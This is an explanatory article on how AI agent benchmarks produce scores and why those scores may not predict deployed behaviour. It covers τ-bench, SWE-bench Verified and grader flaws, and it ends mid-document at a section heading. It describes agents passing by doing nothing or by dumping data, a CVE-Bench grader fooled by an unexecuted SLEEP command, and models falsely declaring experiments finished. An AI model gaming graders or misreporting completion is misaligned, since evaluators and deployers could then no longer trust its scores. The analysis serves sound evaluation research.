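# Validity of agent benchmarks for predicting the behaviour of deployed AI agents

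## How an agent benchmark produces a score and what validity means

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it uses tools to act over many steps. It might query a database, edit files or write to a customer, with each step depending on the result of the last. An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment for the agent to act in and a grading rule. The agent's score is usually the share of tasks it completed, and people rely on that score when deciding whether to release, fund or deploy a model.

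The score records only what happened in the test. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it, such as that the agent understands airline rules or would treat real passengers properly. Those conclusions can overrate or underrate the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used the coding benchmark SWE-bench to help track whether its models had reached a "Medium" level of risk from autonomous action, and that the benchmark was understating what the models could do. Scores that are too low can also be a safety problem, because a developer may underestimate what a model can do.

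### One airline booking, from request to score

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") tests customer-service work. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, built one version around a shop and another around an airline. The airline version has 50 tasks and an invented database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database, and a policy document with rules on fares, bags, payment and refunds.

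A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle in economy on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 am. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and she wants the cheapest option. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She wants to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and pay the rest with a particular credit card. The instruction also requires the model to give only information that the agent asks for.

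Yao and colleagues print a successful run of this task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent. The agent asked for a user ID and the trip details, looked up the customer's profile and searched for direct flights. It found two, at 1 am and 6 am, and the customer rejected both as too early. The customer had not mentioned an 11 am limit before then. The agent then found four one-stop routes, all through Atlanta. Two of them left late enough, and they cost $255 and $261. The customer chose the cheaper one and asked to use both certificates. The agent replied that a reservation can take only one, and proposed using the $250 certificate and charging the remaining $5 to the card. The customer agreed, the agent called the booking tool, and the conversation ended.

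Grading starts at that point and ignores most of the conversation. The grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The benchmark's makers wrote down those actions beforehand. In this task, they are a single booking with those two flights, that split of payment, and three free bags. Li's gold membership makes the bags free, but the booking tool does not work out the allowance, so the agent has to find it in the policy and enter the number itself. If a task also requires the agent to tell the customer something, such as the amount of a refund, the grader searches the agent's messages for the required text. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so an agent that charged for one bag would get the same 0 as an agent that booked the wrong city.

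This only works if each task has exactly one correct end state. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the record, and manually reworded the instruction wherever the customer's answers could lead to a different booking. Grading is therefore fast and needs no human judgement. They concede that a matching database may be necessary but not sufficient for success. The policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any booking, but an agent that skipped the question would still pass if the booking was correct. GPT-4o passed 35.2% of the airline tasks on average.

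### One software repair

SWE-bench Verified applies a similar idea to programming. Its tasks come from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and lists of reported problems, or issues. To build the original *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. For the Verified version, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these for vague descriptions and unfair tests, then chose 500 from those that passed this screening.

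The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. In one issue, from the algebra library SymPy, a function crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The agent edits the code and submits its edits as a patch, and the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. In the SymPy case, the test gives the function the same input and compares the answer with the expected one. Other tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. An issue counts as resolved if the patch passes all of these tests, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved.

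Leading developers have since stopped reporting results on these 500 tasks. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues' *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) lists nine coding benchmarks from the developers' own reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and SWE-bench Verified is not among them. But three of the nine are derived from SWE-bench, and several of the others also run tests on the agent's code, so the mechanism is still in use.

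### The parts of a benchmark

Both examples break down in the same way.

| Part | τ-bench airline | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 customer requests, each with an expected end state | 500 GitHub issues, each with a known fix |
| Environment | Simulated customer and flight database | The project's code before the fix |
| Model | The language model under test | The language model under test |
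| Scaffold | Policy document as standing instructions, tool calls, a limit of 30 actions | Varies by entry |
| Grader | Database comparison and text search | Hidden tests |
| Aggregate score | Average success over tasks | Percentage of issues resolved |

The scaffold, the part outsiders most often overlook, is the prompts, tools and control code that make a model an agent. The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes everything from simple loops to systems that produce and review several candidate patches, and a separate view compares language models directly. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add another component, the harness, which hosts the agent, records its calls and handles the grading. They also warn that the boundaries between these components can blur, since some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold.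 A score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and harness together, even when it is reported as the model's alone.

### From score to deployment

People consult a benchmark before deploying an agent to predict how it will behave in real work. Kirgis and colleagues split the reasoning behind that prediction into separate inferences. One goes from score to capability (the agent passed these tasks, so it has the skill). Another goes from capability to usefulness in the world (it has the skill, so it will help an actual airline or software team). A third goes from capability to safe deployment (it is good at the job, so it can do the job without causing harm). Usefulness and safety are both inferred from capability in this scheme, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since an agent could save an airline money on most days but occasionally do something ruinous.

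Each inference needs its own evidence because each can fail for a different reason. An agent that finds the finished fix in a project's version history passes a coding task without showing the skill being tested. An agent that writes working patches in a style no maintainer would accept has the skill but isn't much use. On safety, Kirgis and colleagues point to one coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and another that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code, which get the same grade under pass-or-fail scoring.

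Kirgis and colleagues argue that accepting a benchmark success regardless of how the agent achieved it confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is a sandbox, and success there matters as a sign of what the agent would do elsewhere. That seems right, but an unexpected route is still evidence of ability if it would also work on the job. The value of any success as evidence depends on whether the agent would still succeed after a small change to its scaffold or environment, which can't be determined from the score alone.

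Weaknesses at different stages may also compound, and Caban (2026) proposes in *Measurement Without Validity* that they multiply. If flawed tasks lose 30% of the signal, an unrealistic simulation 20% and poor grading 25%, then at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% is left. The percentages are illustrative, and the bound is a rough one that Caban does not present as a theorem. Caban could not quantify the grading term for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper. The calculation is therefore a reason to examine every stage, but it does not justify reducing an actual score by some factor.

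### Kinds of validity

Psychologists and education researchers worked on this problem for decades before there were agents to test. They start from the fact that many things worth measuring, which they call constructs, can't be observed directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) contrast a person's height with socioeconomic status. A ruler gives the true height plus some error, and if the ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from income, education, occupation and so on, and if those are poor proxies, taking more readings won't help. "Customer-service ability" and "software-engineering ability" are also constructs, and a pass rate is a proxy for them.

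*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability or trait that people say it measures. A τ-bench score has it, as a measure of rule-following, if agents pass by reading and applying the policy. Yao and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this: they took the policy document away. In the shop version GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes there seem to have come from common sense and competent use of the tools. In the airline version, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score has the better claim to measure rule-following, at least for that model. (GPT-3.5 barely changed on the airline tasks, from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it was making little use of the rules in the first place.)

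*Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks cover that ability or kind of work. A benchmark made only of bug fixes leaves out designing a system, reviewing a colleague's code and working out what the client wants. Coverage is hard to judge when nobody has specified what the tasks should cover, which is often the case. Berndt and colleagues tried to identify what eight coding benchmarks were meant to measure, and found an explicit statement for only two. They had to infer the target of the other six from the tasks.

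*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts a later outcome outside the test. If an airline tried out five agents, the predictive validity of their τ-bench ranking would depend on how closely it matched their ranking by fewest mishandled bookings three months later.

*Ecological validity* is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of use. τ-bench is realistic in that its customer reveals details gradually, as people do, but less so in that the customer is a language model and the airline's rules are simpler than a real airline's. High ecological validity does not guarantee accurate predictions, and a simple, artificial test can still predict well.

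The terms *internal validity* and *external validity* come from the study of experiments, where Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley made them standard in 1963. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment caused the effect in the experiment, and external validity whether the effect would hold for other people and settings. Kirgis and colleagues apply the terms to agents, using internal validity for the match between score and capability and external validity for the transfer from capability to real use. An agent that fails only because its scaffold lacks a necessary tool is an internal problem, while one that copes with mild simulated customers but gives in to pushy real ones is an external problem. The same flaw can be either kind of problem, depending on what the test is meant to measure. For example, a limit on how much text an agent may process might cut off a cyberattack test halfway.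 If the test is meant to show what the agent could do in general, the limit damages internal validity. If it is meant to measure the agent under exactly that limit, internal validity is intact, but the result may not apply to anyone who can let the agent process more text.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks, which splits the step from score to capability into two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A request to change a non-refundable ticket lacks task validity if an agent can pass it without consulting the fare rules. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. If a patch passes the hidden tests but fails on an input they don't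 cover, there is a gap in outcome validity. Because both conditions are "if and only if", an impossible task also violates task validity, and a grader that rejects good work also violates outcome validity.

These terms overlap, and writers organise them differently. Caban and Berndt and colleagues treat content and predictive validity as forms of evidence for construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into seven dimensions, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges. The unified view owes most to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in the 1980s that construct validity includes the other kinds, and that researchers should validate an interpretation or use of a score rather than the test itself. On that view, a benchmark can be valid only for particular interpretations or uses of its scores. The same τ-bench result might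 support the claim that an agent can apply baggage rules but fall well short of supporting the claim that it can replace the call centre.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to computer science through the study of fairness, because they thought researchers there kept confusing constructs with the numbers used to measure them. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied it to two famous machine learning benchmarks, ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and GLUE (a collection of language exercises). The field had come to treat these as measures of "general" vision and language understanding. Raji and colleagues compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. They objected to the claim of generality without denying that the benchmarks were useful.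 They also noted that shared tests in the field began with narrow practical jobs such as speech recognition, where researchers could check test results against performance in actual use. Agent benchmarks in some ways return to practical jobs, but it is still tempting to read "resolves Python issues" as "does software engineering".

### Reliability, pass@k and pass^k

Reliability is the consistency of results when the same agent repeats the same task. It is separate from validity, so a measurement can be reliable and still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that assessed income over a rolling month. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and repeating the calculation would give the same wrong figure. Caban makes the same point about judges who score conversations with an unrealistic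 simulated customer. The judges may agree perfectly on the scores even though the signal is distorted.

Agents vary from run to run because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and in τ-bench the customer's wording changes as well. There are two common ways to summarise repeated attempts. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. Suppose there are T tasks, and the agent attempts task i nᵢ times and succeeds cᵢ times. Then the estimate is

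pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For each task, the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but successes. The corresponding estimate for pass@k is 1 − (1/T) Σ C(nᵢ − cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k), which takes away the groups that contain nothing but failures. (Simply raising the success rate cᵢ/nᵢ to the power k would overstate pass^k on average when the number of attempts is small.)

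Two hypothetical agents each attempt two tasks four times. Agent A succeeds on all four attempts at one task and none at the other. Agent B succeeds on two of its four attempts at each task.

| | Average success | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | (1 + 0)/2 = 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | C(2,2)/C(4,2) = 1/6, about 17% | 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, about 83% |

Which agent is better depends on the job. If a programmer can run tests on several patches and keep the one that works, B is the better choice and pass@k is the relevant measure. An airline passenger gets one conversation, and the airline needs every such conversation to go right, so pass^k is closer to what matters.

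On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly read this as a sign of inconsistency. But if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, with a 61% chance of success on each attempt, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The reported figure is higher because GPT-4o nearly always succeeded on some tasks and seldom succeeded on others. This is fairly good news for a deployer, who may be able to identify the tasks it often fails and send them to a person.

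A high pass^k is only evidence of consistency. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Because this agent does the same thing on every attempt, its pass^8 would also be 38%.

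## Why agents that do nothing can score well

Suppose a passenger asks an airline to cancel a flight and refund a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees the ticket type and refuses. These actions don't change the database, so the correct final database in τ-bench is the same as the starting one. An agent that looks nothing up and sends an empty message also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

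Zhu and colleagues use a cancellation request like this one as their example. The task doesn't require the agent to tell the customer any particular fact. If it did, the grader's text search would have failed the empty agent. By their count, an empty agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), all of this kind, and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks, slightly fewer than an agent that ended every conversation at once.

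More than a year later, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, fed an empty run of the retail tasks to τ-bench's own scoring code. It passed 5 of the 115 tasks, or 4.3%, whereas the earlier figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. Neither paper explains the difference. The two teams may have used different versions of the tasks (Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings describe the benchmarks as they then stood), or they may have defined an empty run differently. Either way, the retail flaw was small but still present. The later test did not cover the airline tasks, where the problem is much bigger.

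Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the scoring code could recognise bad work. They took the record of a successful run and corrupted one of its changes to the database, and the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer to the customer had the same effect. So the code does tell a right end state from a wrong one, and the empty agent gets through because its end state is right. (Something similar can happen in safety tests, where an agent that takes no action also takes no harmful action.)

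### How an able agent loses to an empty one

A hypothetical agent handles bookings well but gives in whenever a customer asks for something the rules forbid. It completes 18 of the 31 feasible airline requests and wrongly grants all 19 forbidden ones. It scores 18/50, or 36%, which is lower than the score of the agent that did nothing. To score higher while still always giving in, it would have to complete at least 20 of the 31 feasible requests.

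This makes the GPT-4o result hard to read. Its average of 35.2% comes to 17.6 tasks out of 50, and the total doesn't show which tasks those were. If they were all feasible requests, GPT-4o completed 57% of the feasible requests. If they were all refusals, it completed none. The total does establish that GPT-4o failed some tasks that the empty agent passed, since otherwise it would have scored at least 38%. Where the grader checks only the database, the obvious way to fail such a task is to make a change that the rules forbid. (All this assumes that the 19 tasks were the same when Yao and colleagues ran their agents.)

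Without the airline's policy document, GPT-4o passed only 10.8% of the tasks, or 5.4 out of 50. Even if all of those passes were on the 19 impossible tasks, it must have failed at least 13.6 of them on average. That makes sense, because without the rules it had little reason to refuse a request. So the tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing are hard for an agent that is trying to help and doesn't know the policy. These tasks may well account for much of what the airline version measures about following rules, which matters when choosing how to fix the benchmark.

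The gap between 35% and 38% is about one and a half tasks, and another set of 50 could easily reverse it, so it is a poor basis for ranking. The more serious problem is that 38% is large enough to obscure differences between agents that do very different things.

### Repeated attempts favour inaction

The empty agent's pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for every k, while the pass^k of an agent with real but imperfect skill falls as k increases. The table compares the empty agent with a hypothetical agent that has an independent 0.8 chance of success on each attempt at every task.

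| Attempts (k) | Does nothing | 0.8 chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 80% |
| 2 | 38% | 64% |
| 4 | 38% | 41% |
| 5 | 38% | 33% |
| 8 | 38% | 17% |

The skilled agent starts with more than twice the empty agent's score but falls behind at the fifth attempt. To stay ahead at k = 8, it would need a success rate of about 89% on each attempt. Under pass@k, the skilled agent instead extends its lead, reaching practically 100% by the eighth attempt while the empty agent stays at 38%.

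Real agents' scores may fall less steeply than this, as GPT-4o's did on the retail tasks, but pass^k falls as k rises for any agent whose results vary from run to run. Reports of pass^k should therefore include the empty agent's score, and the comparison matters more at higher k. On the retail tasks, the empty agent scores only 4% to 6%, so most agents would score higher even at k = 8.

### How much of a score is inflated

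Because of the flaw, the empty agent gets 38 points on τ-bench despite having no ability. Zhu and colleagues write that the flaw leads τ-bench to overestimate performance by 38%, which is true of the empty agent but wrong as a statement about agents in general.

A capable agent that checks the fare rules and correctly refuses will pass the same 19 tasks. An agent that does everything right scores 100% on τ-bench and would also score 100% under a stricter grader, so its score is not inflated. An imperfect agent, however, might refuse because a lookup failed and it gave up, because it misread the request, or because it turns down anything that sounds unusual. Those passes are unearned, and a given agent could have anywhere from none to 19 of them. The final database is the same in every case, so someone has to read the records of the refusals to count the unearned passes.

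Not every agent scores at least 38%. GPT-4o scored below that, and GPT-3.5 scored far below it, at 10.8%. The benchmark awards 38% for inaction, and an agent must actually be inactive, or refuse correctly, to get that credit.

Zhu and colleagues also classify this flaw in two ways. Their introduction presents the empty agent as an example of failed task validity, because it passes without knowing the ticketing rules. Their detailed findings place it under two checks on outcome validity, both of which test whether the expected result is too complex for an agent to reach by guessing or making a trivial change. Their plain-language summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, also gives both classifications, listing the 38% under task validity and later attributing it to the text search and the database comparison.

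*Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, reports task-validity problems in seven benchmarks and gives τ-bench as its leading example. The project's web page also scores seven of its ten benchmarks below 100 for task validity, but τ-bench isn't one of them. It gets 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity.

The right label depends on how the task is defined. If the task was to leave the booking as it is, the empty agent did it and the grader was correct, but the task is flawed because it takes no ability. If the task was to look up the booking, apply the rule and tell the customer no, the empty agent didn't do it and the grader was wrong to pass it. The second definition seems better for customer service, since a passenger whose question goes unanswered hasn't been served. But both are defensible, and they call for different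 fixes (changing the tasks or changing the grader). Someone who relied on the checklist's task-validity score alone would have missed the flaw, which running an empty agent for a few minutes would have revealed.

### Dumping every answer, and guessing

Inaction works against a grader that compares end states. Other graders have other trivial agents that do well against them.

τ-bench's grader searches an agent's messages for required text, which can be as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that simply outputs all the data. It passed every task the empty agent did, plus those whose required text appeared somewhere in the output, for totals of 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. That is only one more airline task and about four more retail tasks, so the effect on scores is minor. It is more worrying that the text search can't distinguish an agent that knows the answer from one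 that has mentioned everything. A more realistic agent that lists several possible refunds gets some of the same benefit.

WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Some of its graders check only whether a reply contains the right string, so an agent can pass by listing the contents of a page. Other tasks are marked "N/A", meaning the correct response is that no answer exists. A language model judges the replies to these tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts an empty reply as correct. A do-nothing agent can pass only a small share of WebArena's tasks, apparently 4.4%.

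When every step offers only a few valid responses, an agent that picks at random may score well. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take ten psychology experiments through a web browser, as online volunteers do. They scored each session out of 100, based on whether the agent finished (15% of the weight), how accurate it was (35%) and whether its data showed patterns typical of people (50%). As a baseline, they wrote a simple script that uses no AI and picks among the allowed keys at random, and ran it ten times on each experiment.

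The script that pressed random keys averaged 31.3, partly because it always finished. Finishing alone is worth 15 points, or about 23 in the two experiments that have no accuracy score and so use different weights. Four inexpensive models averaged 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4, so one of them did worse than the script.

That model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, lost to the random script mainly because it didn't finish. In the 41 of its 100 sessions that yielded enough data to assess its behaviour, it averaged 48.3, much like the other models. All four models often abandoned sessions, usually by declaring the experiment over before it was. Stopping early is a real fault, but it is different from being unable to do the experiments, and the comparison with the random script doesn't distinguish between the two.

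In one experiment, all four models scored below the random script. The participant gathers rewards from a patch that gradually runs out and has to decide when it is worth travelling to a new one. The models chose to stay on 96% of decisions. The random script left fairly often, so it matched the best decision more often and earned more. Comparing the models with this baseline exposes their tendency to stay too long, which a raw score of 25 or 30 out of 100 would not have revealed.

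Fernandez and colleagues also used the random script to debug the benchmark. In an early version, the script too easily passed some measures meant to detect human-like behaviour. In a game about combining elements, for instance, one measure was meant to detect a preference for elements that open up many further combinations, but random play produced the same pattern by chance. They dropped that measure, replaced one in another experiment and tightened two more. After these changes, the random script passed each measure in fewer than half of its sessions.

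### Subtracting the baseline

The easiest fix is to run the trivial agents and publish their scores beside the real ones. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for this, because its makers had reported how well a search engine does. The results can be embarrassing. On a data-collection benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined, a fixed script with no language model came within a point of two frontier models.

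A further step is to take the baseline out of the score. If S is an agent's score and b is the baseline's, both as fractions of the maximum, the corrected score is

(S − b)/(1 − b)

The formula gives 0 to an agent that only matches the baseline and 1 to a perfect agent. It makes most sense for guessing. Suppose an agent can do a fraction p of the tasks and does no better than the baseline on the rest. Then its score is S = p + (1 − p)b, where b is the baseline score, and solving for p gives the formula, p = (S − b)/(1 − b).

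*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this correction. Its benchmark gives an agent millions of items to label and a budget far too small to send each one to a language model, so the agent has to build a method that uses less of the budget, such as a small program. If the agent leaves an item blank, the software fills in an answer that carries no information. In one task, the agent has to say how confident it is that a text is AI-written, and the filler is 0.5. The score is the chance that a random AI-written text gets a higher confidence than a random human-written one, with ties counting half, so giving every text the same confidence, as the filler does, scores 0.5. GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 0.500, which becomes 0 after correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.822 becomes (0.822 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.64.

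The correction is also useful on CogArena, where a random script scores 31.3 out of 100. A raw score of 36.1 is about a third of the maximum, but only about 7% of the way from the random script's score to 100. The best of the four models scored 58.6, which is about 40% of the way.

The correction for guessing works less well on τ-bench. GPT-4o's 35.2% on the airline tasks becomes (0.352 − 0.38)/0.62, or about −5%, which seems to imply negative ability. The correction assumes that an agent without the right skill does what the baseline does, which is nothing. But an agent that fails to understand the fare rules is likely to grant the refund, and so fail a task it would have passed by doing nothing.

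Four hypothetical agents show what this does to the numbers.

| Agent | Feasible requests completed (of 31) | Impossible requests refused (of 19) | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 19 | 38% | 0% |
| Able, but always gives in | 18 | 0 | 36% | −3% |
| Weak, but refuses correctly | 6 | 19 | 50% | 19% |
| Able, and sometimes gives in | 25 | 12 | 74% | 58% |

For an agent that passes all 19 impossible tasks, the corrected score is the share of feasible requests it completed (6/31 is 19%). For any other agent, the score mixes results on feasible and impossible tasks and has no simple meaning. The correction subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another, so it can't change the order of the agents, and the agent that gives in still ranks below the one that does nothing.

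Choosing b is also difficult, because the reliability of a corrected score depends on how thoroughly people have searched for trivial agents. The dumping agent scores 40% on the airline tasks, so it would be a slightly stricter baseline than the empty agent, and someone may still find a trivial agent that scores higher than both.

### Changing what counts as a pass

Publishing the table's two middle columns, the completion rate on feasible requests and the refusal rate on impossible ones, would solve most of this. An agent that refuses all the impossible requests but completes none of the feasible ones is useless, while one that completes every feasible request but refuses no impossible ones endangers an airline's finances. With both rates, an airline could weigh the two kinds of mistake by their cost, which it can't do with a single percentage. But each rate is based on fewer tasks than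 the overall score. With only 19 impossible requests, one task changes the refusal rate by more than five percentage points.

Separate columns still don't show whether an agent refused for the right reason. Benchmark makers can test this by writing each impossible request in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the passenger's ticket is refundable, and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing fails every pair, and so does one that always says yes. To pass reliably, an agent has to respond to the fact that differs, although one that chose between refusing and refunding at random would still pass about a quarter of the pairs. The benchmark's makers would also have to write and check twice as many of these tasks.

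Another approach is to require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant facts. On their web page, Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the agent's process as well as the outcome. In the cancellation example, the grader could require that the agent retrieved the passenger's booking before it refused. An agent that does nothing would fail this check, but a script that retrieves the booking and then refuses every request would pass, so the check needs its own trivial baseline. The check could also fail an agent that reached the right answer in a way the test's makers hadn't thought of.

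*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring a record that the agent prepared the right action without carrying it out. The benchmark covers finance work at construction companies, and many of its tasks involve a payment that the agent must not make without a person's approval. To pass, the agent must prepare the correct payment and leave it for approval, which the environment records as an unexecuted request. The agent fails if it makes the payment, even the correct one, or if it does nothing, since that leaves no record. An agent that made no tool calls scored 0 on all 40 tasks that Srivastava had turned into working tests, while a script of the correct actions scored 100%. The script's score is needed to show that the tasks can be passed, because an idle agent would also score 0 on a benchmark where nothing could succeed.

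The 40 tasks are a small part of the 1,014 that Srivastava has specified, and the zero can't be extended to the other 974. It also covers only inaction, so a script that prepared every payment it came across would need its own run as a separate baseline.

τ-bench could borrow the idea by giving its agents a tool that records a refusal, together with the booking and the rule that forbids the change. The correct final database would then differ from the starting one, and the existing comparison would fail an agent that did nothing.

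Srivastava also advises benchmark makers to remove any group of tasks that a trivial agent can solve. This is reasonable when the tasks have no other value. But following the advice on τ-bench's airline version would mean removing the 19 impossible requests, and an agent that gave a refund to everyone who asked could then get a perfect score.

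## Graders that accept wrong work and reject correct work

Running an agent that does nothing shows whether a grader gives credit for no work. Graders also misjudge real attempts. Some of these mistakes raise scores and others lower them, and a simple model shows how the two combine.

### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes. Let α be the chance that the grader accepts a failed attempt, and β the chance that it rejects a successful one. The expected score is

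S = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

The first term is correct work that the grader accepts, and the second is wrong work that it accepts.

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong work (α = 0.10) and rejects 5% of correct work (β = 0.05). An agent that completes 60% of its tasks scores 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. The score is only one point too high, even though the grader misjudged 7% of the attempts, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. An agent that completes 90% scores 0.855 + 0.01 = 0.865, which is 3.5 points too low. The agents' scores therefore differ by 25.5 points, although their true completion rates differ by 30.

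If a grader accepts 10% of wrong work and rejects 5% of correct work, the measured difference between any two agents is 85% of the true difference (1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85). This does the most harm when comparing the leading agents, which are only a few points apart. An agent that did everything correctly would score only 95%.

The model also predicts what someone would find by rereading the attempts.

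| True success | Score | Recorded successes that are really wrong | Recorded failures that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 7% | 8% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 98% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 73% |

As agents improve, a growing share of the same grader's errors are rejections of correct work. Someone who audits only the failures will find that a larger share of them are unfair, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

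If α and β are known, solving the formula for p gives p = (S − α)/(1 − α − β). With β = 0, this is the correction for a trivial baseline, with α in place of the baseline score. But the formula uses the same error rates for every agent and task, whereas on real benchmarks they vary. A faulty task usually rejects the same correct solution every time, so rerunning the agent doesn't average out the error. An agent whose coding style happens to fit the tests also has a lower β than other agents and can outscore a better one.

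### How each kind of grader errs

Tests run an agent's code on a limited set of inputs, so they accept code that would fail on other inputs. They also reject code that made a reasonable choice the test's author didn't expect. In KernelBench, models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The grader feeds each kernel random numbers and compares the output with a reference program's, but it never varies the input's shape or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of kernels from an earlier project and found that this gap had inflated the share judged correct by about 31 percentage points. The choice of numbers matters too. ReLU, a common operation, turns every negative number into 0, so a test that used only negative numbers would pass a program that always returned 0.

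*String matching* compares an agent's answer with a stored one. If the whole string has to match, the grader rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the stored text only has to appear somewhere in the reply, the grader can accept a reply that contains it after the word "not". Zhu and colleagues estimate that accepting padded and empty replies makes WebArena overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, far less than the fault in KernelBench does. Numeric answers need a tolerance, which can also be set wrongly. Kirgis and colleagues cite CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its accepted ranges were too narrow, so it underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

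*Final-state comparison* ignores how the agent got there, so it depends on a correct record of the right end state and a reliable way to detect it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent guesses at a database's contents and uses the SLEEP command to make the database pause when a guess is right. The grader searched the database's log for that command, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. This overstated performance by 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues found the fault while helping to revise the benchmark.

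OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, had the opposite problem. Some of its tasks use live websites in the Chrome browser, and the grader finds information on each page by looking for labels in the page's code. The websites changed after the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 out of 46 is 28%, this is about the most that the broken tasks could have lowered any agent's score on the Chrome tasks.

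Models used as graders can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but they also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the records of failed runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, along with the policy and the expected actions, and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. Human reviewers had found 25 faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24, but they also flagged 12 and 9 tasks, respectively, that the human reviewers thought were fine. A grader that made such errors would wrongly attribute many of the agent's failures to faulty tasks.

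Mistakes like these are common. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was 20.6% for tasks that test agents and tool use, and 14.1% for coding tasks. These figures cover unclear instructions and unsuitable environments as well as bad graders. They also depend on the agent's accuracy. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. About 58% of its findings matched one of those fixes, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

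### Faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks

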